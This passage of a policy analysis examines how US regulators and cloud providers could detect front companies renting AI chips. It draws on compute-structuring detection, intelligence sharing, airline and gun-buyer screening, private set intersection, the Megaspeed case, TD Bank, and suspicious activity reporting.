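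A customer can hide more deliberately by splitting work among providers. To detect this, Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers verify their customers and report large jobs, under a code instead of a name, to one another or to a central regulator. Whoever held the reports would add up a customer's successive jobs, along with any simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. For a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they suggest collecting reports on possible training jobs starting at 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth of the threshold, so that the pieces of a divided run would still be reported.

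Their method also checks how fast a customer is computing, because a large training run split into successive pieces still needs a lot of computing per second. They would set the limit low enough that anyone staying under it would need three to four years to train a leading model. For a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the limit would be roughly 0.8 to 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. The fictional company's H200s have a combined peak of about 1.0 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so it would face an inspection under the four-year limit but not the three-year one. If it rented half the chips from each of two providers, each would see a customer well under either limit. Only someone with both providers' reports could see that the company was close to the limit.

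Seferis and Fist reasoned through the possible ways of splitting work but did not test the method on real customers. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support the training of a leading model, which keeps the number of reports manageable, but many more companies can supply 1,024 chips. Their calculation starts from a customer's identity code, so a buyer using two unrelated front companies would have two codes and two smaller totals. Data traffic between the jobs might still reveal that the two are connected.

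Heim and colleagues identify one technical failure: training in which the separate sites exchange almost no data. Such training is getting easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Heim and colleagues thought splitting a training run among providers would be impractical at the largest scale, because a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set slightly above the current models. That argument doesn't apply to the November rule's much lower threshold, where two to four providers would be enough.

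### Which records are still useful to an agency

A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis of the Remote Access Security Act lists the US government's ability to see what Chinese technology companies are doing among the benefits of leaving cloud access unregulated. The providers are the ones who see this activity, so the government learns of it only when someone passes the information on. Some of that information would be more useful to an agency than to a provider, and some would be much less useful.

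Providers can easily share identity and billing records with an agency. A customer's name, its declared owners, the type and number of its chips and the hours it used them fit on a few lines and mean the same thing whichever provider sends them. An agency could add up the chip-hours of a customer that used five providers and compare its owners with intelligence that none of the five had. The combined file would be better evidence of orders split across providers than anything a single provider holds.

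Detailed measurements are less useful outside the data center, partly because there are so many of them. Nine readings a second from 1,024 chips would come to about 145 billion over six months. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their method still worked when they kept only one in every 256 power measurements, but even that would produce 40 million readings a second for the fictional order.

An agency could cope with some of this. Each time Rahman and Tajdari trained their program on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99 percent accurate, so one agency might use the same program on data from many providers. It would be harder for the agency to trust the data. A provider that runs its own monitoring beneath a customer's virtual machine has reason to believe the readings, because the customer can't easily change them. But a customer that rents the whole physical machine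 may control the software that reads the chip. An agency would also have to trust the provider, which could send forged readings or old ones from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before they leave the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory tests that don't depend on the chip's own counters, for cases where neither the machine nor its operator is trustworthy. A power probe avoids the counters too, but someone from the agency would have to install it in the data center and make sure nobody interfered with it.

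Support tickets and emails lose the most context when a provider sends copies to an agency. The engineer who answered a ticket may remember that the customer's explanation made no sense and can call to ask again, but an analyst reading a copy months later can do neither. A provider could instead send a short finding, for example that a customer had probably trained a model using about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and had refused to say what it was for. The agency could use that finding, but the provider would already have decided which customers to examine and how much doubt to report.

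## How can secret intelligence about customers reach the decision?

An intelligence agency may know who is behind the fictional Singapore company's holding company, something no provider could work out from its own records. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has recorded a call in which a manager at a Chinese technology group mentions that the holding company belongs to the group. Or suppose an informant at a firm that sets up companies has copied its client list, which links the holding company to five others with different directors, addresses and banks.

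The agency can't just forward the recording to the provider. Perhaps only three people were on the call, so if a salesperson asks the customer about the group by name, the group will guess that someone was listening and change its phones. The agency will then lose a source that may have been useful for much more than one chip order. Even an unexplained refusal can reveal the source if it comes soon after the call. So officials have to weigh the benefit of blocking six months of computing against the loss of everything else they might learn from the source, and they will sometimes let the order go ahead.

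US agencies have tried several ways of using secret intelligence without revealing its source, mostly against hackers and terrorists rather than chip buyers.

### Clearing people at the provider

The most direct way is to give some of the provider's employees security clearances. An agency investigates each employee's background and then lets them see the classified information they need for their work. They can't repeat it to colleagues who have no clearance, and normally have to read it in an approved room or on an approved network.

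The Department of Homeland Security had 1,991 active security clearances for private-sector staff in 2024, including 396 granted that year, according to its inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025). The FBI grants far fewer, though it can give company staff short-term access after an abbreviated background check. The Commerce Department would judge customers under most of the proposals for cloud computing, but it granted no clearances to company staff and shared no cyber threat information with companies in 2023 or 2024, according to the intelligence agencies' inspector general in *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (IC OIG, 2025). That audit covered only information about cyberattacks, so it doesn't rule out private briefings about chip buyers by Commerce's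 Bureau of Industry and Security.

Homeland Security's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program was the most ambitious attempt to let companies use classified information. It grew out of a 2012 pilot with the Defense Department. Intelligence and other agencies supplied "indicators", such as the internet addresses, domain names and files that particular hackers used. Homeland Security analysts reviewed these by hand and passed them over classified links to approved service providers. The providers used them to filter their customers' email and traffic without showing the customers the indicators.

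Few companies joined at first. In the spring of 2014 the program had 40 participants from 3 of the 16 sectors it was meant to protect, and only two service providers were operating, according to DHS OIG's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). Vetting a new provider could take eight months. The two providers received 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, and one of them complained that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. The department later opened the program to all US-based organizations, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it by then, shut it down in December 2023. According to IC OIG, CISA concluded that any presumed successes from classified indicators did not justify their cost in technology and staff.

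This is discouraging, but the program shared thousands of short-lived technical details, many of which other people could find. A fact about who owns a large AI customer is rarer and stays useful for longer, so clearing a few employees at the biggest American providers might be worth the trouble. Those employees would still have to refuse a $13 million order without telling the sales team why. Clearances would do little for resellers, small neoclouds or the data centers in Thailand and Malaysia that the November 2026 remote access rule covers, since the United States would be reluctant to clear most of their staff.

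### Releasing the conclusion without the evidence

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, set up in December 2020, mostly avoids the need for clearances. Its analysts decide which companies could make the best use of a piece of intelligence, remove whatever would expose the source, and send the rest over ordinary tools such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. Morgan Adamski, then its director, said in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that this takes minutes or hours, down from weeks or months. She called declassifying information risky but well worth it.

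The center grew from one partner company to more than 1,300 in four years, according to the NSA. Most are military suppliers, but by Adamski's count about 100 were large firms such as internet and cloud providers. The center's analysts also answer suppliers' questions, and companies send the center leads from their own networks. For one group of just over 20 suppliers, the NSA counted 3.4 million blocked threats, of which 3.2 million came directly from its own indicators. The count is the agency's own, and one hacker's repeated attempts on the same target could account for much of it, but it suggests that stripped-down intelligence can be useful.

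Other agencies have had more trouble. Treasury officials told the auditors that declassified information often arrived without context, and one Treasury unit received warnings from CISA weeks or months after the hackers had been active. CISA also runs a free automated exchange of unclassified indicators. The number shared rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but DHS OIG found that a single company supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection. The number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87.

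A provider can act on an internet address without an explanation because blocking one by mistake does very little harm, but a company name alone is harder to act on. If BIS privately told a provider that the fictional company was a risk, without saying why, the provider couldn't check whether BIS had confused it with a similarly named firm, or weigh the warning against what its own engineers had seen. It would probably refuse the company anyway, because if it went ahead and the warning proved right, it would find it hard to deny "knowledge". The Entity List and "is informed" letters already work much like this, except that they carry the force of law.

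BIS could also steer the provider toward evidence it can find itself. An official who knows the answer from a recording might suggest asking for the holding company's shareholder register or the source of its first bank deposit. If the papers name the group, the provider has its own grounds for refusing. If they are forged, the provider is no better off, and the unusual request may have alerted the customer.

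### The 2015 act that protects this exchange

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law on such exchanges. It directs agencies to share classified and unclassified threat information. It also protects companies from lawsuits, antitrust claims and disclosure under public records laws when they share threat information with the government or one another. Companies must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

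The act lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, then ran on two short extensions (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on officials who, in his view, threaten free speech.

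Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the act's protection doesn't cover anything new. Thirty-five business groups have told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for such sharing, told reporters that he hadn't seen much change without a long-term extension.

For AI chips, the act's narrow scope is a bigger problem than its expiry date. Like the special measures proposed in 2024, it covers cyberattacks but not a front company that trains a model on rented chips. So two providers that shared information about the fictional company's owner would probably get no protection from the act unless they also suspected it of hacking.

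### How the government took over the airlines' watchlist

An agency can have companies send it their customers' names instead of sending intelligence to the companies. American airlines have worked under both arrangements. Until 2009 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave them the No Fly List, of people who may not board, and the Selectee List, of people who need extra screening. The airlines checked their passengers' names against the lists themselves.

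Airlines checked passengers against the watchlists unevenly. People on a watchlist may travel under a shortened or differently spelled name, but before April 2008 TSA had never specified which variations airlines should look for. *Aviation Security* (2008), by GAO, Congress's audit office, covers interviews with 14 of the 95 domestic airlines. Those 14 carried about 70 percent of domestic passengers. They all used different approaches, and some didn't look for similar names at all, so one airline could stop a passenger whom another let on board. TSA knew of several people on the No Fly List who had boarded international flights between 2005 and 2007 because of such failures. Its inspectors mentioned testing name matching in only 61 of 1,145 relevant inspections in 2007.

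Congress had already told TSA to take over the matching for domestic flights, but technical and privacy problems delayed the new system, Secure Flight, for years. Under Secure Flight, the airline sends TSA each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender before the flight. TSA compares these details with the watchlists and tells the airline whether it may issue a boarding pass, must mark the passenger for extra screening, or must refuse to issue a pass. The airline doesn't see the watchlists or the reason for TSA's decision.

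GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012) confirms that false matches became less likely under central matching, though the public version gives no number. Part of the improvement came from using dates of birth, which airlines had not always collected, and a list of cleared travelers whom the old system had kept confusing with suspects. Central matching also let agencies screen passengers against more of the watchlist, and they stopped more people from flying.

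Officials know much less about cases in which Secure Flight misses someone who is on a list. Nextgov's *TSA improves program to check airline passengers against terrorist list* (2009) reports that TSA agreed to assess the system's matching errors. Five years later, GAO found that TSA still lacked timely and reliable information on such misses.

A system that matches names against a list cannot find someone who is not on it. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a plane bound for the United States. A White House review found that the government had held enough information to uncover the plot, but nobody had nominated him for the watchlist. The intelligence did not reach the decision, even though no private company was blocking it.

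Secure Flight also expanded after it began receiving passenger data. According to a 2014 U.S. House hearing, it started by checking passengers against two lists and later assigned every passenger a risk category, using extra criteria to find high-risk passengers who might not be on any watchlist. An agency that received every cloud customer's name might well expand its screening in the same way.

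### How a gun dealer asks the FBI

Since November 1998, licensed gun dealers in the United States have had to check a buyer with the FBI, or in some states with a state agency, before handing over a gun. The buyer fills in a form and shows photo identification. The dealer sends the details by phone or online, and the FBI searches criminal records, warrants and a file of people barred for other reasons.

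The FBI's background check gives a gun dealer one of three answers. "Proceed" allows the sale and "deny" forbids it. "Delay" means that a record might belong to the buyer and an examiner has to look into it. The FBI doesn't tell the dealer why, though a buyer can ask for the reason and appeal. About nine in ten checks produce a final answer almost immediately. The FBI has to destroy the identifying details of approved buyers within 24 hours, which limits how far the system can become a register of gun owners.

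If the FBI hasn't decided within three business days whether someone may buy a gun, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale. In April 2015 an examiner failed to find a drug record that would have barred Dylann Roof from buying a pistol. The dealer sold it to him after the deadline, and two months later he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Congress has since allowed up to ten business days for checks on some buyers under 21.

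The check also gives the FBI information that it doesn't pass on to the dealer. Being on the terrorist watchlist doesn't by itself bar anyone from buying a gun, but a match alerts counterterrorism agents. Between February 2004 and December 2014, people on the watchlist went through firearm or explosives checks 2,233 times, and the purchase could go ahead in 2,043 of those cases. An intelligence agency might sometimes prefer the same arrangement for a front company, so that it could watch what the company did with the chips.

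### Would this work for cloud sign-ups?

Speed and volume are probably smaller obstacles than identifying the customer. Secure Flight handles millions of passengers on a busy day, and a computer can answer most queries in seconds. But these screening systems work partly because travelers and gun buyers are people with identity documents and fixed dates of birth.

| | Airline passenger | Gun buyer | Cloud customer |
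|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A person with an official document | A person with an official document | Often a company, or just an email address and a bank card |
| Time available | Usually hours or more | Minutes, or days after a "delay" | Minutes for a small server, often weeks for a large order |
| Can the seller reverse a mistake? | Not after takeoff | Only by recovering the gun | Yes, by closing the account |
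| Sellers | Airlines flying to, from or within the United States | Licensed US dealers | Providers and resellers worldwide |

Most small customers, including hackers who signed up under somebody else's name, would pass because the agency has no information about them. Even if the system wrongly matched only one customer in a thousand, a provider that opened a million accounts a month would have 1,000 customers waiting for an official to review their files. The same error rate on 1,000 large AI orders would hold up one.

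So queries fit large orders much better. The sales process leaves time for a three-day delay, and the provider can send the names of owners, directors and the paying bank as well as the customer's. For the fictional company, the name that might match is the holding company's. A provider could also start serving a small customer at once and cut it off if a bad answer came later, which a gun dealer can't do after a sale.

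Foreign providers are a harder problem. A data center in Malaysia would give an American agency information about its customers with every query, and some of those customers, and perhaps their governments, would object. BIS could make queries a condition for getting chips, but honest customers who objected could go to providers that don't need American chips.

A query system also lets an adversary test front companies. It could set up ten, place an order through each and keep the ones that passed. Airline passengers can do much the same by checking whether they can get a boarding pass, but a new company is far easier to get than a new identity.

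### Matching two lists without revealing either

A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can reduce how much each side has to disclose. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One common version has four steps.

1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each name into a number. Call a customer's number *x* and a watchlist entry's number *y*.
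2. The provider raises each *x* to a secret power *a* and sends *x<sup>a</sup>* to the agency. The agency raises that to its own secret power *b* and sends back *x<sup>ab</sup>*.
3. The agency also sends *y<sup>b</sup>* for every entry on its list, and the provider raises each of these to the power *a*, which gives *y<sup>ab</sup>*.
4. If *x<sup>ab</sup>* equals *y<sup>ab</sup>*, the customer is on the list.

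Both sides do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime number, so neither can reverse it to recover the other's names. The provider learns only which of its customers match the agency's names. If the two swapped roles, the agency would learn the matches instead.

Companies already use private matching methods on a large scale. Since 2019 Google has let people check their passwords against billions of stolen ones without revealing the password to Google or the stolen list to the user. SecureDNA, a free screening service for companies that make DNA to order, is a closer parallel. It checks orders against a database of dangerous sequences while keeping the orders confidential and hiding the database from people who might misuse it. Its developers have run it on 67 million base pairs from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China. No government appears to have tried private matching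 on cloud customers.

The method suits DNA and passwords because software can compare them letter by letter. The formula in the first step turns "Harbour Holdings Ltd" and "Harbor Holdings Limited" into completely different numbers, so the matching would fail as the airlines' did. Using company registration numbers would avoid this, but only for companies that the agency had already found in a register.

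A hidden list is also hard to check for mistakes or misuse. In 2021 Apple planned to use private matching to find known child abuse images among customers' uploaded photos, and critics objected that governments could pressure Apple to add other pictures. Apple dropped the plan the following year. Providers could abuse the system too, by submitting thousands of guessed company names to find out which were on the list, so the agency would have to limit the number of queries.

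Private matching would not protect the NSA's source in the Singapore case, because once the provider refused the order, the Chinese group could suspect that someone had linked it to the holding company. Before adding the company's registration number to the list, officials would have to decide whether they were willing to risk losing the source.

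## Does the wish to win business distort providers' judgment?

A provider that has good reason to suspect a customer must still be willing to turn down the money. If it accepts the fictional Singapore company's order, it and the reseller share about $13 million. If the company turns out to be a front, most of the harm falls on other people. A provider that considers only its own finances will therefore accept some customers it should refuse, which is a strong argument for letting an agency decide.

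The argument is weaker for hackers, who cause providers trouble that a front company training models does not. Many hackers pay with stolen cards, and their victims complain to the provider, which loses money and sometimes has its internet addresses blocked.

### When a firm will police its customers

The law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. Accountants and lawyers are the usual examples, because a fraud often needs their signature. A lecture handout from QWAFAFEW (2007), a society of finance professionals, summarizes his conditions for using such liability: punishing the wrongdoers directly doesn't work, the market gives the gatekeeper too little reason to act, and the law can induce the gatekeeper to stop misconduct reliably at low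 cost. Embargoed buyers meet the first condition, since American courts can rarely reach them. Whether the other conditions hold depends on providers' incentives.

A provider that cares only about money will check a customer when

*q* × *s* × (*p* × *F* − *M*) > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the customer is a front, and *s* is the chance that a check would expose it. *F* is what the provider loses if the authorities catch it serving a front, and *p* is the chance that they do. *M* is the profit it gives up by refusing the customer, and *c* is the cost of the check.

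Suppose the provider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Singapore company is a front, and that a thorough check would expose a front half the time. Its profit on the order would be 20 percent, or $2.6 million. If caught serving a front, it expects to lose $26 million, which is twice the value of the order, the maximum civil penalty under the 2024 proposed identification rule. If the chance of being caught is 30 percent, the expected loss from serving a front is $7.8 million, or $5.2 million more than the profit. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $5.2 million, or $260,000, far more than its likely cost.

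If the chance of being caught is only 5 percent, the expected loss falls to $1.3 million. The provider then makes more by serving a front company than by exposing one, so it has a reason not to investigate. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a 2017 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this a "head-in-the-sand" approach. It discusses a proposal to make gatekeepers alert a designated regulator earlier and on weaker suspicions. Export law tries to solve the same problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

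Nobody knows the chance of being caught. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But smuggling chips leaves shipping records and missing hardware, which a cloud rental that looks legitimate does not.

### What happened with Megaspeed

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed are a rare public test of a seller's judgment, although Nvidia sold it chips rather than renting them out. Megaspeed showed plenty of warning signs. For The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, reporters followed its business listings to a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur and a near-empty office in Singapore, where they found only two employees on one weekday. The company grew out of a Chinese gaming business and reportedly committed quickly to buying billions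 of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, the month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation but has announced no charges. The Entity List rule of November 2026 covers Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata and five other companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

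*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based partly on Malaysian trade records. The records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the company says it stopped all sales and shipments. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually did. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

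Megaspeed is alleged to have sent chips on to China, and US officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, but neither claim has been proven. China denies the spying claim. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed is paying for the census, which may still be thorough.

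The November 2025 imports apparently broke Nvidia's own ban but may not have broken the law. The United States did not yet require a license to ship such chips to Malaysia, unless the buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese. The chips may have arrived inside other companies' servers. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia had reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro, which build servers around its chips, to audit their customers in Southeast Asia. So Nvidia checked on buyers, but it either couldn't or didn't stop a banned customer from getting thousands of its best chips.

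Nvidia's reasons for the ban are also unclear. It came a month after Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. But in the summer of 2026, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly told a White House official that the company had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang. Nvidia has also said that it asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Either explanation fits the theory, because both investigations and bad publicity give a company reason to drop a customer.

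Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected sales. If it did, the case would be weaker evidence about how ordinary commercial pressure affects a seller.

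### Chinese companies that rented openly

Before the November 2026 remote access rule, a provider could generally rent restricted chips to a Chinese company outside China, as long as it didn't know the computing would support weapons programs or military intelligence. News organizations have documented several such rentals.

| Customer | Location of the chips | What it used | Legal position at the time |
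|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Japan, through Datasection | 15,000 Blackwell chips | Lawful |
| INF Tech, an AI developer in Shanghai | Indonesia, through the telecom company Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Lawful without a military or weapons use |
| An unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 servers with Nvidia chips | No publicly known US finding of a violation |
| Megaspeed's apparent customers in China | Malaysia and Indonesia | Not public | Not necessarily unlawful |

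The *Wall Street Journal* reported INF Tech's rental in November 2025 and the unnamed company's in June 2025. In the June case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, trained models there and planned to take the results home. Malaysia's trade ministry was checking the reports and promised to act firmly against any company that broke Malaysian or international trade rules (Fortune, 2025).

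Most of these providers broke no law by taking the business, so the rentals don't prove that they misjudged anyone, but they do show that providers will not enforce a policy the government hasn't written. A detail in the Malaysian case is more troubling. According to the *Journal*, the data center asked the Chinese company, which had been renting through a Singapore subsidiary, to sign through a Malaysian company instead, because Singapore was attracting more scrutiny. A provider that suggests a less conspicuous customer name helps create the kind of front that customer verification is meant to expose.

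### How TD Bank saved money on monitoring

For decades, banks have faced large penalties for missing criminal customers, and some have still chosen to save money on detecting them. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and bank regulators.

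The bank's executives had not let its compliance budget grow from year to year, even as profits and risks rose, a policy staff called the "flat cost paradigm". From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system failed to monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

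TD Bank got this result by spending too little on detecting launderers, without needing to approve any particular one. The penalty, after almost ten years of failures, was less than half of one year's profit for its Canadian parent. A regulator's cap on the size of the bank's US business may have hurt more, because it stopped the growth that the savings had helped pay for. BIS can similarly limit a cloud provider's growth by refusing licenses for the next generation of chips.

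The TD Bank case is a warning about cloud providers. Government examiners regularly inspect large banks and still took years to stop TD Bank's failures, and no examiner inspects a cloud provider's customer checks. But the public learned about TD Bank because it was caught, and we can't tell from one case how many banks spend enough on compliance.

### Providers that turned customers away

Providers do sometimes give up paying customers without a government order. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because Parler had not removed posts that encouraged violence. That July, Amazon shut down accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, after Amnesty International published research on how NSO used Amazon's servers. In 2025 Microsoft partly cut off the Israeli defense ministry.

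Their terms of service gave them the right to do this, and they had good reasons. Other customers, employees and investors may object to a notorious client, and a provider that keeps serving one after a public warning can hardly claim ignorance. But in all three cases the provider acted only after outsiders had published evidence or a public crisis had begun. Concern for reputation works well when a customer is already known, but it does little about an obscure front company, which the provider may prefer to keep obscure.

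### When checking costs more than the customer earns

The same calculation can lead a provider to refuse harmless customers. Suppose a small foreign company would spend $20,000 a year, earning the provider $4,000, but tracing its owners would take $5,000 of staff time. The provider would lose money by checking the company and risk a penalty by accepting it unchecked, so it will refuse the company even if it is almost certainly honest. If many customers from one country are like this, the cheapest policy is to refuse them all.

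In a 2023 strategy, the US Treasury defined de-risking as banks cutting off or restricting broad categories of customers instead of managing the risk of each. It found that profit was the main reason banks did this. The customers most affected were small money-transfer companies that many immigrants use, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little business to offer.

Liability can also drive away honest customers by raising prices. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeepers will charge more to cover their expected penalties, and that the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding clients. In the example of the Singapore company, a provider that skipped the check would face an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.3 × $26 million, or $780,000, and could add 6 percent to the price. An honest start-up might go elsewhere, while a front for an embargoed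 buyer has fewer alternatives and would probably pay. Hamdani adds that liability also makes gatekeepers monitor their clients, which works against this effect.

Cloud companies have also turned away whole classes of customers. Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers based in Russia and Belarus in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The November 2026 rule could have a similar effect on Southeast Asian companies with unfamiliar owners. There is little evidence so far on whether providers are refusing such companies, and many would not announce it. The danger is that providers will be strict with small customers who are expensive to check and lenient with large, profitable ones.

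### Why neoclouds find it harder to refuse

Microsoft took in about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so a $13 million order is less than half an hour's revenue. But the Singapore company's order for 1,024 chips would take up about a quarter of the chips at a neocloud with 4,000 H200s. Many neoclouds also borrow heavily to buy chips, and they owe interest whether or not anyone rents the chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest, made an operating profit of $324 million in 2024 and paid $361 million in interest. Microsoft provided 62 percent of its revenue that year.

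How much a provider loses by refusing a customer depends mostly on who else would rent the chips. The table uses the same $26 million penalty and shows how likely a provider must think getting caught is before exposing a front company pays better than serving it.

| Provider's situation | Profit lost by refusing (illustrative) | Chance of being caught needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list for its chips | $0.3 million | About 1 percent |
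| Can rent some of the chips to others | $2.6 million | 10 percent |
| Chips would stand idle, with costs already paid | $10 million | About 38 percent |

A neocloud with a waiting list can be careful without losing much business, but the same company may become careless when demand falls. A small firm also has less to lose. If a $5 million fine would bankrupt it, the threat of a $26 million fine is no stronger a deterrent. But size does not guarantee care, as Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed shows.

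### What agencies want

Officials have no share in the $13 million, but they have other interests. They may have to explain to Congress why they approved a front company, but they will probably never hear again about an honest start-up they refused. This encourages caution in individual cases. It can also encourage delay, because officials can't be proved wrong until they decide.

In the Megaspeed case, Commerce moved slowly and then quickly. It opened its investigation in 2024 but put the company on the Entity List only in November 2026, about two weeks after the scandal around Jensen Huang broke. The remote access rule came out a week before the listing, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal. Morrison Foerster notes that lawyers and others were predicting intense oversight from Congress at the time.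 The timing suggests that public attention mattered, though Commerce may have had good reasons to wait, since a listing can warn a suspect during a criminal investigation.

Officials also tried to influence who was blamed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. Commerce stressed that others had written the remote access rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The joint statement on Megaspeed credited the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

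Companies can lobby an agency as well. In late summer 2025 Nvidia's general counsel called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of chip export controls, to ask whether his bureau had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. The *New York Times* and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's investigation then stalled, according to *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The Commerce and Justice departments disputed press accounts of the case and said the Justice Department took the lead as a result of the June inspection, without mentioning the call.

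The largest distortion may come from trade policy, as when BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule under a deal with China. The government also has a financial interest in some sales. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would take 25 percent of the revenue from H200 chips sold to China. He has also shown that he cares about the seller, since AsiaOne reports that Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang under pressure from Trump.

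These interests affect different customers from the ones a provider is tempted to accept. The Singapore company is too small for Washington to trade away a restriction for its sake. Its application would more likely wait behind cases that Congress was asking about. Governments do negotiate over Tencent's and Alibaba's access to chips, so an agency's decision about either company may depend as much on relations with China as on its file.

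## Why do firms that must report suspicions report too much?

A provider that doubted the fictional Singapore company could refuse the order and give up a profit of about $2.6 million. If the law let it report the customer and still fill the order, it could keep the profit and would only have to do some paperwork. Several proposals for the cloud rely on such reports. American banks have filed them since 1996, and they file so many that the US Treasury now wants fewer weak ones.

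### How a bank comes to file

A bank's monitoring software compares transactions with patterns that have meant trouble before, such as a run of cash deposits just under the $10,000 threshold above which the bank must report the cash itself. Each match raises an alert. An analyst reviews the account's history and either closes the alert or passes it to a senior colleague, who decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report (SAR). GAO explains that banks must generally file when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more.

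The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau with a database that investigators can search. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. It may keep the customer but must not reveal that it has filed. In September 2026 regulators confirmed that, within that limit, it may discuss possible fraud with the customer (Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*).

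Few alerts lead to an inquiry by law enforcement. In 2017, 19 large American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants the rules changed. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of SARs. At those rates, 1,000 alerts produce about 40 SARs and one or two inquiries.

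### Why silence is riskier than a needless report

A bank can be fined for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer, and the law protects it from being sued over the report. Riggs Bank paid $25 million in 2004, and AmSouth paid $50 million. FinCEN's three penalties in fiscal 2025, including one against TD Bank, totaled over $1.3 billion. One bank reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. The case was an embarrassment for the system, but the bank was not fined.

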